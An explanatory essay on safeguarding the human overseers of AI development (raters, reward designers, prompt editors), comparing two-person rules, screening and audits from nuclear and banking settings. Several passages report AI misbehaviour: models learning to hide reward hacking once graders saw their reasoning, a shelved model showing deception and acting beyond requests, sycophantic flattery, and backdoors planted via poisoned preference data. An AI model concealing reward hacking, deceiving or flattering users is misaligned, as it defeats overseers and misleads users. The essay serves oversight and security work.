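# Redundancy, separation of duties and audits for the human overseers of AI

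## The people an AI feedback pipeline depends on

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants depend on human judgment at almost every stage. People write the rules for good behaviour, score the system's outputs against those rules, choose the tests it must pass, and decide whether customers get it. An overseer is anyone whose judgment decides what a company trains an AI system to do, what the system may do, or what the company releases. Overseers include senior staff at the developer and raters, who score or compare AI outputs, usually as paid work under written guidelines.

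Nuclear weapons crews, banks and accountants have long refused to leave a critical step to one person. They require a second signature, vet new hires, divide up duties and audit the records. Most of these practices have some counterpart in AI development. How well they work there depends a good deal on why an overseer fails. The hardest case is when several overseers make the same mistake for the same reason.

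### From guidelines to release

The best-known way of turning human judgment into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model trained to predict text from a very large body of writing, which will reproduce whatever that writing contained, including offensive or false passages. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the method into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would prefer and can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

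The usual reward model works on pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a gap of about 2.2 means that nine raters in ten would pick A. Training moves the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that raters really made. The formula has no term for whether A is true, or safe, or well written. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the confident wrong answer gets the higher score, and the last step of RLHF then applies that preference to far more outputs than any person will ever read. (Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. The raters' choices matter just as much there.)

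Before raters see any output, someone writes the guidelines, choosing which qualities to judge and how to word the question. Coyne cites considerable research showing that tiny changes in wording shift people's answers. The same person often also decides who may rate, how many raters see each item, what gets a rater removed and how to combine disagreeing answers. According to Coyne, developers' technical reports often give only some of the reasons for these choices, or none.

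Raters then decide the individual cases, and Coyne distinguishes three things they may be doing. They may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, giving evidence about some fact (including what a community finds offensive), or exercising a kind of authority as members of a representative group that settles how the system should behave. A rater who is extending the designers' judgment or reporting a fact can get it wrong, but it is much harder to say what would count as a mistake by a rater exercising authority. Most controls on raters assume that a right answer exists.

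Training staff decide how much each score counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank description of this stage. The company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published specification of intended behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, so whoever sets the weights has a great deal of power over the result.

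Evaluators decide what to measure. At OpenAI that meant automated test sets, hands-on sessions by experienced staff (which the company calls "vibe checks"), safety evaluations, and trials on a small share of real users. Someone then has to weigh the results and decide whether to release the model, and occasionally decides against it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had earlier described as state of the art in software engineering and several other fields. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

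### When a person is a trusted component

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure would break the system, whether or not it deserves confidence. A person is trusted in the same sense when no later step would catch their failure. A rater who misjudges one comparison is barely trusted, because thousands of other comparisons dilute the error. A person who sets up a reward signal may be completely trusted, perhaps without knowing it.

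*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a reward signal gave the company's models an unintended habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The signal was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Although the personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, the habit spread to the rest, probably in part because outputs from one round of training became training data for another. No evaluation score dropped. Users and employees noticed the pattern, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause.

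The goblins harmed nobody, but the same gap can let through something more serious. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer (the "chain of thought"), and safety staff read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works only if training does not reward reasoning that looks innocent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model on a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

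Anthropic accidentally made this mistake more than once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses the most recent case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, drawing on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A technical error exposed the reasoning of the Claude Mythos Preview model to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the error, since about eight would have shown it, provided the reader knew that exposed reasoning was a fault. An earlier, separate error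 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a check of that size would almost certainly have missed it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, and does not consider these incidents typical of the company's safety work.

Assigning a person to a step in the pipeline does not by itself make that step a check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at the time. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it creates an illusion of control.

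### Mistakes, shared mistakes and abuse

The easiest failure to deal with is an honest mistake by one person, such as a tired rater misreading a question or an engineer getting a setting wrong in one environment. This kind of failure differs from others in that another competent person looking at the same item would probably have got it right. The exposed reasoning at Anthropic seems to be an example, if Redwood has guessed correctly about how it happened.

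Adding more overseers does not correct a mistake they all share. Overseers with the same training, guidelines or tastes go wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce, which is known as correlated error. OpenAI's sycophancy episode is an example. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations before launch generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy specifically. Users in the small trial also liked the new model. They were similar to the users whose clicks had helped cause the problem, and people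 tend to like being agreed with. A trial with ten times as many of these users would have given the same result with more confidence.

Some of the expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because user signals were positive. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the testers' monitoring had partly worked, but they had no power to intervene. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later committed to blocking launches on qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good.

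In deliberate abuse, the person knows the right answer and acts against it, out of conviction, for money, from a grudge, or under threat. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began giving users controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had bypassed the existing code review for changes to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Newsday reported that xAI promised new measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

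An earlier incident at xAI is a borderline case of this category. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. By his account the employee meant well, but one person was able to make a change that should have required two. Users caught it because xAI left the prompt open for anyone to read.

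Tampering with ratings would be much harder to detect than tampering with a prompt. *SAFER* (2025), a study of what reward models learn from preference data, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted a harmful backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) by corrupting as little as 0.5% of the preference data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is 500, which one rater could supply.

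Coercion looks just like abuse from the outside, but it needs a slightly different remedy. An employee acting under threat may badly want someone to notice, and a control that relies only on the threat of punishment gives them another reason to keep quiet.

### What each control was for

Most of the available controls come from settings where people feared that one person would do wrong or make a mistake. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a critical action, chiefly to stop an insider from acting alone. Personnel reliability programs combine initial screening, continuing observation and the power to remove people who are, or become, unfit for a sensitive post or open to pressure. Separation of duties, an accounting control against fraud, splits a process among roles so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or abuse.

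Controls on raters address a more modest problem, carelessness. To measure each rater's accuracy, project managers mix ordinary work with gold-standard items, which are tasks whose answers they have fixed in advance. They also compare raters' answers on the same items to find those who are guessing. A consensus label combines several raters' judgments, by majority vote or a statistical model, so honest mistakes cancel out when raters make them on different items.

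An audit is a later review of decisions, records or processes by someone who did not make them. It can uncover both accidental errors and abuse, and the prospect of an audit deters some abuse. The most radical approach is to shrink the trusted computing base, the parts of a system, here including people, whose failure can break its security. This addresses every kind of failure, because a person with no power over an outcome cannot spoil it. None of these measures was designed mainly to catch mistakes that overseers share, although an auditor who thinks differently from the people being audited comes fairly close.

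### A thousand code changes

Suppose an AI coding system proposes 1,000 changes to a company's software. Of these, 100 contain a serious defect, such as a security hole or a bug that corrupts data, and the other 900 are fine. Overseers must accept or reject each change without knowing in advance which ones are defective.

The 10% rate makes the arithmetic easy and is probably pessimistic. *Between the Commits*, a 2026 study of one codebase written wholly by AI, found genuine errors in 15 of 105 code-generation events, or 14.3%. But eight were errors in the tests, three were failures to update tests, and only four were in the code itself. The AI corrected all 15 before the code entered the project's permanent record.

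If a reviewer checks 1,000 changes, catches 80 of the 100 defective ones and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones, the company accepts 875 changes, 20 of them defective. This assumes the reviewer reads every change properly, which cannot be taken for granted. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests, the changes programmers submit for review, in which 64.7% drew no comment and 18% got some version of "looks good to me". A change may draw no comment only because it was fine. But an equally accurate reviewer who read just 400 of the 1,000 changes, picked at random, and approved the rest unread would catch about 32 defects and miss about 68.

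Whether a second reviewer would help depends on which 20 defects the careful reviewer missed. If the misses are scattered because the reviewer was bored or interrupted, someone else would catch most of them. But if all 20 involve timing errors between programs that run at once, and nobody on the team has learned to look for those, a colleague with the same background would accept the same 20. Accuracy statistics will not reveal abuse, because a reviewer who knowingly passes one extra defective change misses 21 where an honest one misses 20.

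The reviewers' decisions may also become training data. Suppose the company rewards the model for accepted changes, and defects of the kinds that reviewers catch fall from 80 to 20 in the next batch of 1,000 changes, while the timing errors they miss stay at 20. Total defects have fallen from 100 to 40, but the reviewers now catch half of them instead of four fifths, even though their skill has not changed.

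## Requiring two people to approve an action

The American military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, and enough of its procedure is public to see what such a rule needs in order to work.

### Nuclear weapons

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a unit marks out no-lone zones around weapons and critical components, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Entry controllers let in only people who qualify, and a controller cannot act as the second person for someone inside. Each member of the pair must be able to recognise a wrong step promptly, stop it at once and report it. The pair must keep to these rules until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

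Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, both people must be certified under a personnel reliability program, trained in nuclear safety, and assigned to that particular task. Two people with only interim certification may not pair up. An unqualified person may enter only with two qualified escorts, who must also be able to spot an incorrect act. Leaving a person alone with the opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if that person touches nothing. A member of a larger team may go out of sight into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon.

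Some of the protection is physical. In American missile silos, launching a missile takes two keys, which President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes as too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Vaults for critical components can have two padlocks on every entrance, and no one person is allowed to be able to open both. During some maintenance at launch sites, the crew also closes a door with a numbered seal and checks the number with an office elsewhere when fitting the seal and again when breaking it. Crews receive seals daily and are not allowed to keep spares on site, so even two people working together would have trouble replacing a broken seal unnoticed.

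The aim in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an older version of these rules, was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an unauthorised act. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The change may be only editorial, but the new wording is more accurate.

The rule suits this work for several reasons. Opening or arming something is a discrete action, so a second person has a chance to refuse. Technicians follow written steps exactly, so departures are visible. The locks and keys prevent one person from simply bypassing the other. Both people also know the task well enough to recognise a violation, whereas someone without that knowledge could only watch.

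### Software and shared secrets

In mandatory code review, a programmer cannot add a change to the company's code until a colleague approves it. The system that stores the code enforces this by rejecting unapproved changes. Multi-party authorisation applies the same rule to commands, such as copying a confidential file or logging in to a server that customers are using. One person files a request, and the system holds it until a second person approves or refuses it. If the second person approves, the system carries out that one action and logs both names.

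Code review fits the conditions less neatly than weapons handling does. The action is discrete and the barrier can be strong, but there is no written list of correct steps for a new change, so the reviewer has to work out whether it is right. That is even harder for other kinds of AI output. Normally the two people are the author and the reviewer. If an AI system wrote the change and no programmer read it before submitting it, a single approval means that only one person has read it.

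A secret, such as the key that decrypts a file, can be protected with a k-of-n scheme, in which n people hold shares of the secret and any k of them can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For k = 2, it uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10, the second receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, and so on. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can calculate its height at x = 0, which is 7. A single holder has only one point, which isn't enough to find the secret because lines of every slope pass through it. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, because with ordinary whole numbers a share could reveal something about the secret.) For larger k, the method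 uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

Spare holders are useful because people fall ill and go on holiday. If each holder is out of reach 10% of the time, a scheme that needs both of two holders stalls 19% of the time, while one that needs any three of five stalls about 0.9% of the time. If each holder also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that corrupt holders can recover the secret is 0.01% in the two-holder scheme and about 0.001% in the five-holder scheme. Both schemes are most vulnerable when the holders combine their shares on one computer, since whoever controls that computer then has the whole secret. Some newer designs avoid this by letting the holders jointly approve each use of the secret without ever assembling it.

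### Finding an accomplice

Those figures assume that a corrupt person cannot choose their partner. Suppose again that each employee has a 1% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. Two people permanently assigned to each other defeat the rule only if both are corruptible, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a corrupt member of a team of 50 can ask any of the other 49 to approve the action. The chance that at least one of them is corruptible is

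1 − 0.99^49 ≈ 0.39

The 39% and 0.01% figures are not directly comparable, because the 39% assumes that the first person is corrupt and the 0.01% does not. A corrupt employee has a 1% chance of getting an accomplice if the partner is assigned, and a 39% chance if the employee can choose. If the 50 people work in 25 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of some pair are corruptible is about 0.25%. If they can choose their partners, any two corruptible people could find each other, and the chance that the team contains at least two is about 8.9%. Programmers often pick their own reviewers, which is convenient but makes it easier for a corrupt programmer to find an accomplice.

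The 39% figure also assumes that the corrupt employee knows whom to ask. In practice they would have to approach colleagues without knowing who would agree, and one of them might report it. If honest colleagues report half of such approaches, the chance of reaching an accomplice before the first report is only about 2%. If honest colleagues decline and say nothing, the chance is 39% again. Assigning approvers at random has the same weakness. If refused requests raise no alarm, an employee can keep submitting them until an accomplice is assigned. The Air Force's duty to report may therefore matter about as much as the pairing.

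The corruption of two approvers is probably not independent either. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in its study of AI security that a recruiter need not reveal who they work for, and can fit the story to the target. The recruiter can tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the scheme will make it more open, and tell one who thinks AI is moving too fast that the scheme will slow it down. Colleagues often share such opinions, so one story may work on several of them. If each partner has a 1% chance of being corrupted, but a 20% chance when the other has been, a fixed pair fails 0.2% of the time, twenty times as often as if the two were independent. Screening approvers can lower the 1%, but it does less about a belief that most of the team holds.

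### Model weights and production changes

RAND's main concern is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The third of RAND's five security levels is the first intended to stop insiders. At that level, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement. It lists the likely ways to do so as a feature that forces a change through, direct access to the files, and flaws in the approval system.

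Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights. RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data can leave, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. If requesters could choose any approver from their own group, a corrupt one would have a 63% chance of finding an accomplice in the first group, 39% in the second and 17% in the third. Requiring a particular executive's approval for copies removes most of that choice. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the caps. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

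Anthropic adopted two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists it with change management, endpoint software control and limits on the flow of data out of secure systems. Anthropic counts more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It has since rewritten the policy behind them, and it redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. The redaction is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check details such as who chooses the second approver and whether an emergency bypass exists.

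The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly RAND's third level. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A two-person rule for copying weights would not have prevented that, because using a model does not require copying its weights. Know-how is even harder to protect this way. In a follow-up study, RAND notes that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Someone can often take them without any single step that a second person could refuse to approve.

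### The changes to Grok's prompt

Changing a chatbot's prompt, by contrast, is a discrete action that a two-person rule handles well. xAI failed to control such changes twice in three months. In February 2025, an employee acting alone told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin, the co-founder, blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He added that the system was working as it should and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. But users could see the change only once it was live, whereas a two-person rule would have required a second approval beforehand, however well the recruit had absorbed the culture.

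The second change, which made Grok talk about "white genocide", came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. xAI had a review rule by then, but someone was evidently able to bypass it. In its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the company did not say who had done so, or how.

Besides promising checks against unreviewed changes, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could review every change, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers its automated systems missed. Only the checks amount to a two-person rule. Publication and monitoring mostly catch changes that have already reached users, and publication works only if the published prompt matches the one in use. Still, they might catch a bad change that two employees agree on, which a two-person rule would let through.

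### When extra people make things worse

Adding a third or fourth approver may not make a system safer. The political scientist Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, although many experts had favored more guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) describes the three ways Sagan thought redundancy could backfire. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that brings down the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy it. Likewise, each extra guard raises the chance of hiring a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 5% among five guards and 18% among 20. The second is social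 shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance and even added some problems, such as hurried background checks and overtired staff. But he showed how much the conclusion depends on the assumed strength of the effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and the guards' chances are independent, the two assumptions give these results:

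| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible, because many facilities use large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that guards become useless at six. He admitted that there was no public data on the real curve, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks in which both sides carry weapons like those used in laser tag. Guards know when such a test is under way, though, so it would probably understate shirking.

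He also pointed out that a small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule, while a larger one can make sure that nobody is alone where one insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A traitor also matters less in a larger force. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 is unlikely to change the outcome.

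Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument in a computer simulation. Traitors could make hiring more guards backfire, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to one. The simulation kept the capacity to supervise guards constant as their number grew, so its results mainly apply to organisations that add guards without adding supervision.

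Much of the disagreement about approvals goes away once we separate the number of people who may approve an action from the number who must. Sagan's traitor problem grows with the number who may approve, while the benefit Bunn describes comes from the number who must. A company can require two approvers and still draw them from a small group, without letting the requester choose them.

Shirking is harder to prevent by design. A lone reviewer who catches 80 of 100 defective code changes does better than two who each catch only 50 because they rely on each other. If their misses are unrelated, the two together find 75. Each must catch more than about 55% for the pair to beat the lone reviewer, and more than that if they tend to miss the same defects.

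A failure at an American air base fits this worry, although the published accounts do not establish why people skipped the checks. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with nuclear warheads that nobody had meant to load. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups that should have checked the missiles before take-off did not follow the procedures. The navigator had the last chance to notice, but he inspected only the harmless missiles under the right wing and did not look at the left, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from the military's own news service, DVIDS. Munitions handlers at Barksdale, who followed their procedure, found the warheads after the plane had landed.

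## Screening and monitoring the overseers themselves

A two-person rule is little protection if both people are dishonest, drunk or under threat. The American military therefore also uses its personnel reliability program to screen and monitor people who work with nuclear weapons.

### How the nuclear program works

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) starts by limiting how many people need monitoring. Anyone with access to the weapons and the technical knowledge to misuse them, such as a missile crew member, holds a "critical" post. Someone with access but without that knowledge, such as a crane operator, holds a "controlled" post. Cooks and clerks on the same base hold neither. Commanders must keep the number of both kinds of post to the minimum the mission needs, and officials review the list every year.

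Before anyone starts nuclear weapons duty, a certifying official interviews them in person and reads their personnel file, and medical staff review their health records. Investigators check their background and repeat the check every five years. Drug tests are mandatory, and people in certain command posts also face random lie-detector tests. Candidates must be dependable, alert, competent, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and must have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

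After someone starts the job, the certifying official must observe them often and may review their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records, including records of their off-duty life. Everyone in the program must report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability. A short illness, a new prescription or a few stressful weeks can be enough to take someone off nuclear duties temporarily.

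Removal takes the form of either suspension or decertification. A suspension lasts up to three months, though the certifying official can extend it to a year, and it does not start the process of permanent removal. Decertification removes the person and goes on their permanent record. The official must give reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a more senior official must approve the decision. Some grounds leave the certifying official no discretion, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a security clearance, and the official's own loss of confidence in the person, which is much vaguer than the others. People can sometimes return. After decertification for an alcohol disorder, for example, they need intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable medical opinion.

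Outsiders cannot easily judge how well all this works. Each service must report every year how many people it certified and decertified, but the manual includes only a blank form for the figures. Even the totals would not help much. If a commander decertifies 40 people, most of them for drinking or debt, nobody can know whether any of them would have caused harm.

### Failures among trusted people

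The known failures are more informative, though we can't tell from them how many others the program prevented. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a study of people inside nuclear command systems, describes research by Herbert Abrams on the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. About 1,000 of the 5,000 service members there were certified. In one year, certified people at the base committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of this involved the weapons, but the program had judged these people emotionally stable.

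In January 2014, during a drug investigation, the Air Force discovered that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly test on their duties, some of them by text message. It first implicated 34 officers and later more than 90, about half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had known and kept quiet. All of them worked under a program that required them to report one another. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that they needed perfect scores to win promotion, so they were all under the same pressure. Screening people one at a time does not detect pressure that affects the whole group, and observation by peers fails when the peers are taking part.

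Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* concludes from past cases that managers trust background checks far too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years.

Screening does not protect against coercion. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. They kidnapped the families of two managers. Both managers gave in at the same time and for the same reason, which no check on their characters would have predicted.

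Ongoing monitoring should work better than a check at hiring, because people change. Schouten reports that insiders who develop a motive over time are probably more common than those who join with one. He also cites a Pentagon study of American spies, in which about a third had gone through an important life event, good or bad, in the six to eight months before they began spying. In the study's 1980s group, 74% of spies acted for money alone. In the 1990–2007 group, 7% did, while 57% had divided loyalties and 22% were disgruntled. A credit check is a sensible way to look for financial motives but a poor way to look for divided loyalties or disgruntlement.

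Observation also depends on colleagues reporting what they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some of them to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his fellow workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

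Superiors can be just as reluctant to report concerns. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, removing him would have required a long, cumbersome procedure, and he was about to transfer to another base anyway. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist, and neither was, which is the same shirking problem raised in the debate about guards.

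### One betrayer among 5,000

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 97% of the saboteurs had done something beforehand that worried supervisors or colleagues. The study looked only at known saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also cause worry. If one employee in ten does something worrying at some point, which doesn't seem high, an organisation of 5,000 with one saboteur would have to investigate about 500 people if it acted on every worry.

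The same arithmetic limits formal screening. Suppose that one of 5,000 people will betray the organisation, and that a screening process flags 90% of betrayers and 5% of everyone else. That is probably generous to the process. It will flag about 250 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is the betrayer is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 4,999) ≈ 0.0036

or about 1 in 280. For a flag to mean even odds of guilt, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 5,600.

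A second, equally accurate test on the flagged people would leave about 12 innocent people flagged if its errors were independent of the first test's, and the chance that someone flagged by both is the betrayer would rise to about 6%. But an engineer with relatives abroad and a large debt is likely to set off both tests. If half of the 250 innocent people fail the second test as well, that chance is only about 0.6%.

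These numbers look hopeless if a flag leads to an accusation. They look better if it only means that the person gets a different job. Among the people who pass the first test, the rate of betrayal falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 47,500. An organisation with plenty of applicants might accept losing 250 good ones for that, and Pentagon policy has been that denying someone certification is not a punishment. (Whether it feels like one is another matter.)

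### Whom an AI company could screen

Screening a small staff would produce far fewer false alarms. RAND's proposed caps would give at most 170 people access to model weights. The same 5% false-alarm rate would flag eight or nine of them, few enough for a company to investigate each case properly and offer other work where doubts remain.

Weights are only part of what needs protecting. The nuclear sector's test of access plus knowledge would also cover the engineers who set reward signals, the people who can change a live prompt, and anyone who can approve a release alone, some of whom may never touch the weights. A company would therefore first have to list the jobs that one person could abuse unnoticed, then try to shorten the list.

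A private AI company would have weaker tools than the Pentagon for screening its overseers. It cannot order government investigators to vet its staff, and American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on them. More realistic measures are interviews, reference and criminal record checks, logs of what people do on company systems, and a clear route for reporting concerns.

Very little of this screening carries over to raters. Developers often hire them in large numbers through contractors, for short periods and in several countries, and many have no supervisor who sees them at work. The nuclear program calls for extra interviews, drug tests and credit checks for people outside routine observation. No developer is likely to do that for thousands of people paid to compare chatbot answers, and it would be unusually intrusive for such work. A contractor can check identities,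 which makes it harder for one person to hold several accounts, but it can offer little assurance about raters' motives. Motives matter because a single rater could supply enough corrupted comparisons to plant a backdoor.

Even ideal screening would not prevent most honest mistakes. The nuclear program prevents some by removing people who are drunk, ill or exhausted, and Schouten argues that careless insiders are probably more common at nuclear facilities than malicious ones. But the reviewer who misses 20 timing errors because nobody taught them to look would pass every check, and as far as anyone knows, so would everyone who worked on OpenAI's sycophantic update.

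### The recorder at OpenAI

A pending American criminal case gives a rare view of how an AI company catches a suspected insider. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper, and OpenAI estimated that it had been placed there about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he does not face an espionage charge.

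ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced the device. The room had no camera, but corridor footage allegedly showed the engineer, who had no authority to use the room, nearby about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded him going in and checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag containing his identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

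If the allegations are true, the company found the recorder before it identified a suspect. None of these accounts credits a hiring check or a worried colleague with the discovery. The complaint does mention possible warning signs, repeated queries to an office tool about meeting rooms and calendars. Those look damning now, but before anyone found the recorder they would have looked much like those of an employee trying to book a room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that the complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder. Few innocent employees would write such prompts, so they would be a far better warning sign if the company could see them.

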